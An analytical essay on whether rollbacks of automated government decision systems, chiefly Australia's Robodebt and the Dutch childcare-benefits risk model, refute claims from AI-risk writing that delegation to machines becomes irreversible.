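# Rollbacks of automated government decision systems as evidence on whether delegation to machines can be undone

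## The claim that delegation is hard to undo, and what counts as undoing it

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, an official decision about a person. It may be a fixed formula or a model that has learned from data. Governments use such systems to calculate benefits, flag suspected fraud and grade exams, and three governments have publicly had to abandon one. Australia dropped Robodebt, which raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their yearly income, and promised to repay the money it had collected. The Dutch government promised compensation to parents whom its tax authority had wrongly treated as childcare-benefit fraudsters. It also withdrew a risk-scoring model that had contributed to those errors. In August 2020 the UK government abandoned the algorithm that had graded students whose exams it had cancelled because of the pandemic.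 *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recounts that the government went back to teachers' assessments after a public outcry.

Delegation means moving a decision from officials to an automated system, wholly or in practice. Several writers on AI risk have predicted that it works like a ratchet, with each delegation making the next one easier and the return to human decision harder. A government that withdraws a system after protests is evidence against this prediction, but how strong the evidence is depends on exactly what the writers predicted and how much the government undid.

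### The argument about states

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people might lose influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit, with no AI system ever seizing power. They begin their chapter on states by asking why governments serve their citizens at all. Elections are the most visible reason, but they argue that a larger one is that governments need people as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and clerks, and each of these groups can withhold something. Even a dictatorship has to staff its police. They draw a comparison with rentier states, which live off oil or similar income. Rulers there depend less on taxing the population, and the population has less hold on them.

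Three incentives then push governments to automate. First, states compete, and a state that keeps humans in charge of defence, economic planning and regulation may fall behind one that automates them. Second, software runs around the clock, applies new rules almost at once and, after the initial outlay, may cost less than officials. Third, rulers gain control over their own administration, because software does not take bribes, build a rival power base or refuse instructions on grounds of conscience, as officials can.

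As officials and taxpayers matter less, citizens lose several kinds of leverage. If AI profits supply most of the tax revenue, a government loses little by neglecting education or cutting back civil liberties. Protest weakens because the police can predict it and break it up early, using machines in place of people who might have refused. Citizens still vote, but the politicians they elect rely on AI systems for advice about which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the law currently is. There is no longer an official who can bend a rule for a family in trouble, and anyone who wants to check the system's decisions may need another AI system.

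The incentives explain why a government would delegate, but not why it couldn't change its mind. A ministry that automates to save money has every reason to stop when the system costs more than it saves. The irreversibility has to come from citizens losing the leverage to hold a government accountable for its mistakes. Until that has happened, a reversal forced by angry voters is roughly what the argument predicts.

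The chapter doesn't use the word "ratchet", and the paper is less absolute than its reputation suggests. Its abstract warns of an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence", and the conference version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), keeps that phrase. But the paper concludes that it is still possible to intervene, and it lists the location of any tipping points among its open research questions.

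Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, claims outright that delegation becomes irreversible in a future with AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. Sahoo argues that governments chase the most visible crisis, and institutions cut out human deliberation because it looks slow and expensive beside the machines. People who no longer decide lose the ability to decide, and then the ability to object. Sahoo writes that "impossible contestation locks human disempowerment into irreversibility." In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments add safeguards such as registers for contesting decisions. The simulation isn't based on any agency's records, so its numbers illustrate the argument but can't confirm it. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*,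 likewise predicts a "slow and irrevocable decline of human autonomy", with a tipping point after which relying on human decisions no longer makes sense.

The sociological objection comes from Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, who complains that the feedback in gradual scenarios only reinforces the risk. People in these scenarios mostly watch instead of organising, striking or voting a government out, although machine-breaking in nineteenth-century England and recent strikes over AI in the creative industries suggest that people do resist. The objection is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest and argue that it will stop working, but their argument depends on security forces that don't exist yet. Robodebt, the Dutch scandal and the UK grades are real cases of the resistance that Jedlička finds missing.

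### What would make delegation stick

Five mechanisms could turn a series of sensible-looking delegations into a ratchet.

The most obvious obstacle is the loss of staff and skills. Fallback capacity is the people, skills and records that an agency needs to decide without the system, and an agency that automated a decision ten years ago may employ nobody who has ever made it. The loss can start before automation, because firms and individuals stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, as Kulveit and colleagues point out in their chapter on the economy. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the loss with equations in which people learn at a rate proportional to $H(1-D)$, where $H$ is human capability and $D$ is the share of work they delegate. When $H$ is near zero, people learn almost nothing, and the paper concludes that even complete removal of the AI cannot restore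 the skill. That holds only when $H$ is exactly zero, because the same analysis has capability growing from any positive starting level. The equations do support very slow relearning, which may be no better than none for an agency with a queue of claimants, though a real agency can also hire people who learned the job elsewhere.

A system is also harder to cancel once a finance ministry has written its expected savings into next year's budget, because someone then has to cover the shortfall. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, compared six American welfare systems and found that agencies can gain political credit far more easily for saving money and catching fraud than for preventing hardship. New York's labor department publicised more than $36 billion in "prevented fraud". The department could not document the figure when the State Comptroller's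 auditors asked for its basis, but it was still politically useful. Dedyaev adds that this imbalance isn't fixed, since Los Angeles County set out to measure the homelessness its program prevented and so had a figure to report.

Other systems get built on top of an automated one. A payments office, a fraud team and a debt-collection unit may all use one system's output, so switching it off halts all three. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) extends this to whole economies, in which nobody could separate essential infrastructure from AI without risking collapse, much as nobody can shut off a power grid without immense harm. Jedlička, drawing on research into path dependence (the way past choices narrow later ones), notes that lock-in often has less to do with technical superiority than with sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate; a bad system can therefore become locked in too.

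Opacity affects how the remaining officials behave. Most keep a human override, the legal and practical power to replace the system's result. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares them to a Ming emperor who still held the vermilion brush while others drafted what he signed. Officials stop using the override because they take all the blame if they wrongly overrule the system, but can blame the machine if they go along with it. Opacity also makes repair harder, because if nobody can reconstruct how the system reached its results, it is hard to tell which past decisions need correcting.

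The last mechanism is a change in the law. Dedyaev finds that in Illinois, statute underpins the system that assigns people to health plans under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. If a recipient makes no choice within ninety days, the plan the algorithm selected becomes fixed. The system covers roughly 80% of the state's recipients, and a manager can't simply switch it off. Law can also hold a system in place for good purposes. Washington State's legislature twice passed laws to keep a system for young people leaving foster care focused on helping them.

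Dedyaev describes an "institutional ratchet", and in none of his six cases did ordinary management reverse a system that was costly to claimants. Reversal took courts, legislatures or scandal. I would not rely on this too heavily, partly because one researcher coded all the cases and conflicts leave more records than quiet corrections do. His ratchet is also slightly different from delegation. It is a drift from helping claimants towards policing them, and a system can become harsher while its share of decisions stays the same.

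### Three claims under one name

People who say delegation is hard to undo may mean any of three things. Rollbacks, in which a government withdraws all or part of an automated decision system, provide different evidence about each.

The no-return claim is that governments almost never take delegated decisions back. Sahoo comes closest to making it. A single rollback refutes "never", but "almost never" is a claim about a rate, and three cases that became famous because governments reversed them can't be used to estimate it. Estimating the rate requires knowing how many systems governments started and how many they kept. Even a system's survival doesn't prove that delegation is hard to undo, since some systems last because they work and nobody wants them gone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and permanently lose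 every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence or temporary delegation isn't enough. By that standard, a rollback shows that the means still existed in one country in one year.

The net-growth claim is that the total amount of delegation keeps rising even when some systems are cancelled. It is consistent with a government scrapping one system and starting four. A falling total would be evidence against it, as would a field of decisions that stays with people for years after a rollback. Re-delegation, meaning automating the same or a similar decision again, makes a rollback temporary. Counting systems can mislead, because scrapping one that settles a million claims a year can outweigh launching a dozen small ones. Most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs only this claim, since they expect people to lose influence through many small shifts.

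The threshold claim is that delegation is reversible now and stops being so once machines outperform officials and the state depends less on its citizens. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, offer a model with this shape, though for an individual learner and not a government. The learner has a skill level $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and hands a share $p$ of tasks to an AI with skill $\theta_a$. Skill and reliance change together:

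$$\dot\theta = \theta(1-\theta)\big((1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\big)$$

$$\dot p = \kappa\, p(1-p)\big((1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big)$$

In the skill equation, practice on the tasks the learner keeps raises $\theta$, and disuse on delegated tasks lowers it with strength $\Delta$. In the reliance equation, the squared terms are the errors of the learner and the AI, so reliance grows whenever the AI's error is smaller, at a speed set by $\kappa$. The system has two stable end states: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each. It runs through a balance point, which lies at half skill and one-third delegation at the paper's default values ($\theta_a = 0.5$, $\Delta = 2$). A better AI moves the boundary so that more starting points lead to no skill.

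However, the trap depends on reliance following performance. If $p$ is fixed, there is only one stable level of skill, and if $p$ is zero, skill recovers fully from any level above zero. A government order to roll back a system sets $p$ to zero from outside, regardless of performance. The model therefore gives a reason to doubt that an agency would return to human decisions on its own, but no reason to think that a minister couldn't order it to. For there to be a point of no return, the threshold claim also needs a state in which nobody can make the minister give the order, which is the lost leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

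The threshold claim is about conditions that haven't arrived, so past reversals can't refute it. Nor can they refute the reply that only crude systems are reversible. But parts of the threshold claim can be tested now. If it is right, governments' capacity to work without automated systems should already be shrinking fastest where those systems perform best, and governments should be slower to cancel accurate systems than inaccurate ones that provoke similar anger.

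### How much a government can undo

News of a withdrawn algorithm rarely settles how much of the delegation a government took back. Take an invented case. A regional agency pays a heating allowance, and forty caseworkers used to decide who qualified. The agency then installed a program that stops the allowance whenever a home's electricity use looks too low for anyone to be living there, and kept six caseworkers for appeals. After a winter of wrongly stopped payments and a crowd outside the assembly, the responsible minister promises to scrap the algorithm. There are five depths of rollback that the promise could cover:

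1. Past decisions. The agency reopens the stopped cases and pays households what they missed. The program keeps running, perhaps with a more generous cut-off.
2. The tool. The agency switches this program off. It remains free to buy another one that looks at water meters instead.
3. Automation of the task. No software decides the allowance any more, old or new. Six caseworkers now do the work of forty, and the queue grows.
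4. Staff and skills. The agency hires and trains thirty-four more caseworkers and rebuilds the files that it let lapse.
5. Legal authority. The assembly repeals the clause that lets a program stop an allowance, so a later minister who wants to try again has to win a public vote first.

The steps are listed roughly from those an agency can start within a week to those that take years, but a government can take them in any order. It can switch off the program without paying the households still owed money from last winter. It can also repeal the program's legal authority before the agency has hired any caseworkers, in which case payments stall.

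The ratchet mechanisms hinder different levels of undoing. Opacity and booked savings hinder repayment, because the agency has to work out who lost what and then find the money. Dependent systems make the tool hard to switch off. Lost staff makes a ban on automating the task fragile on its own, because with six caseworkers and a growing queue, the pressure to buy a new program starts within weeks. If the law has come to require the program, even the minister's first step may have to wait for the assembly.

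How quickly Michigan undid its delegation to MiDAS, an unemployment-benefit system that falsely accused roughly 40,000 people of fraud, depends on what counts as undoing it. Dedyaev writes that turning the system on took a single administrative decision and reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. But his table shows that the automated fraud findings ended in 2015, two years after they began. The legislature amended the law in 2017, and the compensation settlement followed in 2024. Michigan therefore ended the automated findings fairly quickly but took about a decade to address the past decisions. The state still uses the law to pursue benefit fraud, now within tighter limits.

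## Robodebt: what the official record shows

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's federal government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 current and former welfare recipients without a lawful basis. Justice Beach (2026) gave those totals in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, when he approved the latest compensation deal. Most of what we know about how it happened comes from the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The commission was a public inquiry that could compel documents and testimony. The most useful evidence on the ratchet starts in early 2017. The scheme's faults were public by then, but it ran for almost three more years.

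### How income averaging created debts

Australian law sets income support fortnight by fortnight, so someone who earns little in a given fortnight gets help for that fortnight, whatever they earned earlier in the year. The tax office holds employers' pay figures, which may cover a whole year. Income averaging divides the yearly figure evenly across fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights at a warehouse. Her contract ends, and she draws benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reporting no earnings. The tax office has a single figure for her, A$26,000. The program divides it by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had nothing. To see what that costs her, take an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight that shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. At fortnightly income $y$ she is entitled to

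$$b(y) = \max\big(0,\; 500 - 0.5\max(0,\, y-100)\big)$$

Her true entitlement was $b(0) = 500$, which is what she got, so she owes nothing. The program instead calculates $b(1000) = 50$ and counts A$450 as overpaid 13 times. That makes a debt of A$5,850, which the scheme's 10% penalty raises to A$6,435.

The errors don't cancel out. On the same averaged figures, she should have received A$50 in each fortnight she worked, but she claimed nothing then, so the program had no underpayment to set against the debt. The result also depends on the dates the employer reported. With the exact dates of her contract, the program would have spread the money over 13 fortnights, calculated A$2,000 for each and found no debt. Employers only had to report the tax year.

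Averaging works for people with steady pay, and officials had occasionally used it before, usually with the recipient's agreement. But many people on benefits don't have steady pay. Students often don't, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. The department that designed the scheme had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. According to a summary of the inquiry's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, officials found in 2014 that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. Some of those differences may have been small, but the Commission concluded that the method was overwhelmingly inaccurate.

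### The checks that disappeared

For years before Robodebt, officers had used matched tax and benefit records to pick out the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and most likely overpayments. They treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle it, required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

Under Robodebt, a possible overpayment became a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. Officials planned to process 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. After the full launch in September 2016 they sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files that officers had previously reviewed in a year. The Royal Commission found that officials had deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Recipients had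 to account for earnings up to five years old, although the department's own website had advised them to keep payslips for six months, and some of their employers had gone out of business.

Trials in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have foreseen that most cases would end in averaging. Others responded and confirmed their yearly total, which was correct, but nobody had warned them that the program would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

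The Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase, as AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) reported. A person could override a debt only on appeal, after it had been issued. Officers had worked on the 2015 trials, but they relied on the same tax data when nobody answered. The bad rule therefore predated the software and would have been just as unlawful if a person had applied it. Automation did remove the officers who might have phoned an employer to check.

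### Warnings that did not stop it

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the law on who was entitled to them. In late 2014 lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with that law. In February 2015 Human Services officials sent ministers a brief noting Social Services' advice that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, signed the brief on 20 February. By 3 March officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal in which they left out averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

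The scheme came closest to an early end in the summer of 2016–17. Newspapers published many stories about false debts, including an account of a young man's suicide, and the national council of welfare organisations wrote to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to make repairs, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Instead, ministers attacked the critics. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, used information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

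The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had meanwhile begun a review that included the scheme's legality. Social Services gave him new in-house legal advice that approved averaging "as a last resort" and cited no statute or case. It handed over the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it. Officials then falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts on the information available, and that its rules reflected the law. Human Services restarted the system. For the next two years ministers used his report to answer journalists, the opposition and a critical Senate committee, so the review probably made the scheme harder to stop.

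Appeals didn't stop it either. Recipients could take a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members could set it aside. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions rejecting the legal basis of Robodebt. The Commission counted at least 424 tribunal cases against averaging, according to the minister Bill Shorten in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Human Services corrected each successful appellant's debt but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions. An appeal by Human Services would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explained, but it didn't appeal.

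In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that averaging tax data to determine entitlement was not permissible, and officials never asked for a final version.

### What ended it

In 2019 two recipients, Masterton and Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court. Government lawyers told Human Services in March that averaged tax data could not establish Masterton's debt. The department recalculated the debt as nil, hoping this would end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But the same lawyers suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. In September he advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt unless other evidence showed a steady income over exactly the dates the employer had declared.

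Deanna Amato's debt was A$2,754. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, explained that officials had written to her old address, added a penalty when she didn't reply, and taken her tax refund. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. The following week, days before the hearing, it conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful. On 27 November the court made orders that both sides had agreed to. The orders described the conclusion that she owed a debt as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense" (Information Age, *Court finds robodebt unlawful*).

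No judge heard the argument about averaging, though later accounts often say that a court struck the scheme down. The Solicitor-General's advice stopped Robodebt, and officials couldn't bury it as they had buried earlier advice because cases were pending. Until then, every warning had gone to people who could leave it in draft, withhold it or deal with it one appellant at a time. Now a judge was about to rule in public, and the government's own adviser had told it that the law was against it.

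If 99,404 people had averaged debts by late January 2017 and about 433,000 had them in the end, roughly three-quarters of the people affected received their debts after the faults were public knowledge. The share may be a little lower, since the January figure leaves out debts from the 2015 trials.

Repayment took much longer than switching off the scheme. Recipients began a class action on the day of the November announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the unjust enrichment claim, and the government then promised refunds. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The class action settled in November 2020 without an admission of liability, as The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) reported. The settlement added A$112 million, mostly for interest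 on the money the government had held.

In 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the first settlement using documents that the Royal Commission had uncovered. The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, and Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the first, including A$475 million for compensation. About 116,000 people had registered by March 2026. They can choose between a fixed payment, of A$1,000 or A$1,750, and an individual assessment of their losses. The administrators expect to finish paying in July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

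### Did the ratchet hold?

Savings already counted in the budget are the best-supported of the ratchet mechanisms. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from income matching, and in two later budget updates it extended the scheme to further years of old records. The Commission describes officials who were acutely aware of how much the savings mattered to ministers. But this evidence explains why the scheme started better than it explains why it lasted. While Robodebt was running, it became clear that it would never reach the promised total, and the government kept it going. The budgeted savings could explain that, but so could ministers' reluctance to admit a mistake.

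The loss of staff and skills did much less to delay the scheme's end. The designers wanted as little human involvement as possible, preferably none. But the online system failed so badly that Human Services had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries. The department was rebuilding some of its human capacity while the scheme was still running, and the Commission's overview gives no sign that a shortage of officers delayed the end.

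The algorithm was simple enough that lawyers had spotted its flaw before launch, but officials didn't explain the calculation to recipients, which protected the scheme. Debt notices left it out, and a recipient who wanted to appeal could hardly work it out from the department's papers. The algorithm's simplicity later made repair easier, because it was clear whether a debt rested on averaging.

Robodebt was easier to remove because Parliament had not authorised income averaging. Social Services had warned that averaging required new legislation, and officials avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging to Cabinet. This let them start quickly but left the scheme open to Amato's legal challenge. If Parliament had changed the entitlement rules to permit averaging, the Solicitor-General would have had no grounds to advise against it. The Commission thought such a bill would have met strong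 opposition in Parliament and outside it, so seeking legislation might have prevented Robodebt altogether, but if the bill had passed, the scheme would have been far harder to remove.

Ministers' public defence of the scheme mattered at least as much as any of these. After January 2017, stopping would have meant conceding that the critics they had attacked were right. This made the scheme harder to reverse, but it had little to do with automation. Ministers can refuse to back down over a road or a tax, and officials can hide legal advice about a scheme that runs on paper. Robodebt is therefore better evidence that governments are slow to admit their policies are unlawful than that delegation to software is hard to undo.

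Robodebt also complicates the account in which citizens lose influence over a government once it stops needing them as workers and taxpayers. Welfare recipients had little economic leverage over the Australian government even in 2017, and press coverage and protest on their behalf brought only a pause of a few months. They were protected by a statute, a court that the government obeyed, and publicly funded lawyers. Those protections would not automatically disappear if the state came to depend less on people's labour, although Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the state might then have less reason to maintain them.

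### How much the government undid

| Depth of rollback | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions | Refunds and cancelled debts from 2020, with compensation payments expected until 2028 | Largely complete, but slow |
| The tool | An end to debts raised solely on averaged income, November 2019 | Complete |
| Automation of the task | Data matching with the tax office continued | Little |
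| Staff and skills | Temporary staff during the scheme, with no clear sign of a lasting rebuild by 2023 | Little |
| Legal authority | A court declaration against averaging as sole proof, but no ban on automated debt decisions | Partial |

People who received a Robodebt letter and then found enough payslips to have their debt calculated properly get nothing from the second settlement, because the government never raised an averaged debt against them. Beach considered this fair, but some of those excluded objected that they had been through the same ordeal.

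In 2023 the Royal Commission was still recommending that the government check the legality of the data exchanges then operating between the tax office and Services Australia, as Human Services is now called. It also proposed more social workers, more face-to-face help and a training college for staff, which suggests that the agency's human capacity was still limited. The Commission asked for a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to audit it, and the government accepted this at least in principle. Such a framework would allow delegation to machines to continue under regulation.

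### What an inquiry can establish

The Commission obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. Such records can show who received which advice and when, and they changed the legal position. When Justice Murphy approved the first settlement in 2021, he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. SBS's *Victim of bungled robodebt scheme says she's 'furious' with the government's response* reported that he preferred to assume a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy. Five years later, with the Commission's documents available, Beach wrote that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it certainly became clear by 2017.

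It is harder to prove what individuals intended. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had misled Social Services officers while they prepared the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corruption, including Morrison and Catherine Halbert, a Social Services official. The Royal Commission had found that Halbert also knowingly misled the Ombudsman or tried to. The anti-corruption commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities, but it referred nobody to prosecutors because key admissions made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial. The new claim in the class action, that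 officials knowingly or recklessly abused their powers, also never reached trial. Beach thought the claim was strongest for the period after 2017 but not easy to prove.

An inquiry also can't establish what would have happened without the court cases. The class action might have forced the same concession a year or so later. It began on the day the government gave way, so its lawyers must have prepared it before they knew the result. The government might have quietly dropped the scheme because the savings were disappointing, or a new government might have ended it after the 2022 election. Human Services might also have gone on correcting debts one appeal at a time, as it had done for more than two years. The documents show that officials were prepared to do that, but not for how long.

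The record exists because Robodebt had already collapsed and an opposition party that had promised a royal commission won the election. A similar scheme that nobody took to court would probably have left only a few unpublished tribunal decisions and a favourable Ombudsman's report.

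## The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal: what the official record shows

The Dutch system that people usually mention alongside Robodebt scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain a mistake, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. Unlike Robodebt's software, which calculated debts itself, the Dutch system never decided whether a family owed anything. Officials stopped payments and demanded money back under a rule that judges upheld for years. Michiel van Nispen (2024) began his presentation of a parliamentary inquiry's findings on the affair with a mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, whom the tax authority had told to repay €125,000. Whether cases like hers are evidence about delegation depends on how much of the decision officials had handed to a machine.

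### How a family lost its benefit

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid parents part of their childcare costs. The benefits office, which was then part of the tax authority, makes payments during the year based on provisional figures and settles the final amount afterwards. Parents report changes in their income or childcare hours, and once a month the office's computer system drafts new decisions.

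From April 2013 to November 2019 the office ran those drafts through a risk classification model before paying. The finance ministry explained the model in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Employees had built it from thousands of applications that officials had already judged correct or incorrect. It looked for features more common among the incorrect ones, such as a long distance between home and childcare, and weighted each by how well it separated the two groups. Every draft got a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% scored below 0.2. The office sent the highest-scoring drafts to its reviewers, and the number depended on how many they could handle that month.

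Until a selected application had been reviewed, a new applicant received nothing, sometimes for months, and an existing recipient who had asked for more kept getting the old amount. The reviewers did not know the score or the reason for the check. They compared the application with the legal conditions and asked for documents if something looked wrong. If the parent didn't send them, or the office lost them, the reviewer cut the benefit.

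What happened next depended on the "all or nothing" rule. Take an invented mother whose childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 90% of that, €10,800, and she has to pay the other €1,200 herself. She falls behind and pays only €900. Call the full cost $K$, the amount the childminder actually received $P$, and the state's share $q$. A proportional rule would reclaim the state's share of the gap:

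$$R_{\text{prop}} = q(K-P) = 0.9 \times (12{,}000 - 11{,}700) = 270$$

Under all or nothing, any gap could cancel her right to the benefit altogether:

$$R_{\text{all}} = qK = 0.9 \times 12{,}000 = 10{,}800$$

She owes €10,800 because she was €300 short. If officials find the same gap in each of three years, she owes €32,400. The tax authority could also label her as having acted with "intent or gross negligence" and refuse her a payment plan on that basis. In some periods it applied this label to anyone whose debt was above a set amount.

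### What the model decided and what people decided

The finance ministry has repeatedly pointed out that the model did not decide entitlement. But the model determined who would be checked, and under a rule this harsh a check was dangerous for applicants. A benefits-office study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), counted almost 93,000 selected applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of them, and applied the intent-or-negligence label to about one in eight of the childcare cases.

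The model's hit rate of 60 to 70% suggests it was probably quite good at predicting who would fail the check, but it is weak evidence that the model could identify cheating. The strict reviewers who decided what counted as a hit had also made the earlier decisions used to train the model. If a reviewer treated a €300 gap as an incorrect application, the model learned to look for people likely to have a €300 gap. One of its strongest signals was a small parental contribution, which usually means a low income.

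The study tested whether reviewers treated files selected by the model more harshly than files selected in other ways. Staff coded 1,200 files of each kind, and two outside professors validated the design and results. The rent comparison turned out to be unusable. The childcare comparison was better, because the office could use a list of parents who received large amounts, which it assumed carried more risk. Reviewers treated the two childcare groups much alike. Among parents who hadn't fully answered a request for documents, 71 of 221 in the model's group got a reminder, compared with only 14 of 197 in the other group, although the law required one before the office stopped a benefit. Parents who objected or asked for a revision succeeded in 46 of 67 cases in the model's group and 51 of 81 in the other. Reviewers did mark the model's group more often for manual checks of every later change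 (233 of 600 files against 186), so one high score could affect a parent for a while.

The office was studying its own conduct, and it deliberately left open whether the model had picked the right people, because nobody can reconstruct that now. But the comparison makes it hard to blame the model for the harshness. The model selected more than 80,000 people, and the government later recognised around 5,500 of them as victims, a small part of the tens of thousands it has recognised in all.

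Many of the others were harmed without any score. From 2013, special teams investigated childcare agencies that they suspected of organising fraud, and the tax authority treated an agency's customers as a group. Officials called this approach "80/20" and accepted that it would hit honest parents, who had no way to escape it. The model's score sometimes ended up in these investigations. The ministry denied this to parliament in December 2021 but corrected itself four months later (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022).

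The all-or-nothing rule itself came from legislators, officials and judges. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, traces it to 2004. This parliamentary committee had questioned ministers and officials under oath. The Council of State, which advises on bills, had recommended a hardship clause so that officials could depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the office had so many payments to make that it would have to work like a machine, and that exceptions would be sand in the gears. Parliament passed the law without the clause. The committee found that the law did not necessarily require the all-or-nothing reading, but the administrative courts upheld it until October 2019.

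Kulveit and colleagues fear the loss of officials who can bend a rule. The Dutch benefit system lost such officials in 2005, eight years before the model existed, also for the sake of efficiency. Human reviewers were present at every step, but their presence helped the parents very little.

### Nationality in the score

The model included a yes-or-no question about whether the applicant was Dutch, and a "no" raised the score. Employees added it partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians that was in the news in 2013, and partly because they had seen more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality, some of whom struggled with the forms. A deputy ombudsman questioned it that same year and concluded that the rules didn't discriminate by design but might do so in their effects.

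The model scored people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, which many retellings get wrong. Nationality alone could not get anyone selected. Its weight fell over the years as the model's data came to include more correct applications from non-Dutch parents. The office dropped it for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for rent benefit after April 2019, because it no longer predicted much. Still, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, held in July 2020 that using nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, since less intrusive means were available.

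A second indicator drew little attention until 2022. It measured how long ago someone had received a citizen service number, and the office's own documentation said this was meant to show how long the person had been in the country. The ministry compared the roughly 79,000 people whom reviewers had checked between 2014 and 2019 with everyone receiving the benefits. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those checked. Some of that follows from the rules, because people with the lowest incomes get the largest benefits, but the ministry conceded that it couldn't rule out bias as well.

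### How the reversal came about

Officials at the social affairs ministry warned in August 2013 that reclaiming the whole benefit was a severe punishment for parents who had known nothing. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on a few hundred families whose benefit the tax authority had stopped. Ministers and senior officials treated this as an isolated case that they had already solved. The committee attributed the delay to court rulings that upheld the practice, responsibility spread over several ministries, and fear of the financial, legal and publicity consequences of admitting the problem. Its chair, Chris van Dam, said in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (2020) that ministers and top officials had had several chances to choose differently.

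Journalists and judges broke the deadlock. RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw investigated the tax authority's use of second nationality, and Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reported that the data protection authority was examining whether this was ethnic profiling. On 23 October 2019 the Council of State, the final court of appeal for benefit cases, abandoned the all-or-nothing rule. In November an official advisory committee concluded that the tax authority had been institutionally biased against the families in the Ombudsman's report.

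The model last ran that same month. The office moved its reviewers to a growing pile of objections and complaints, and without reviewers the model's selections were no use. Managers shut the model down for good in July 2020 because the office had not properly described the privacy risks and safeguards, as European data protection law requires. A harmful practice had produced so many complaints that it took away the staff the model depended on, which none of the ratchet mechanisms predicts.

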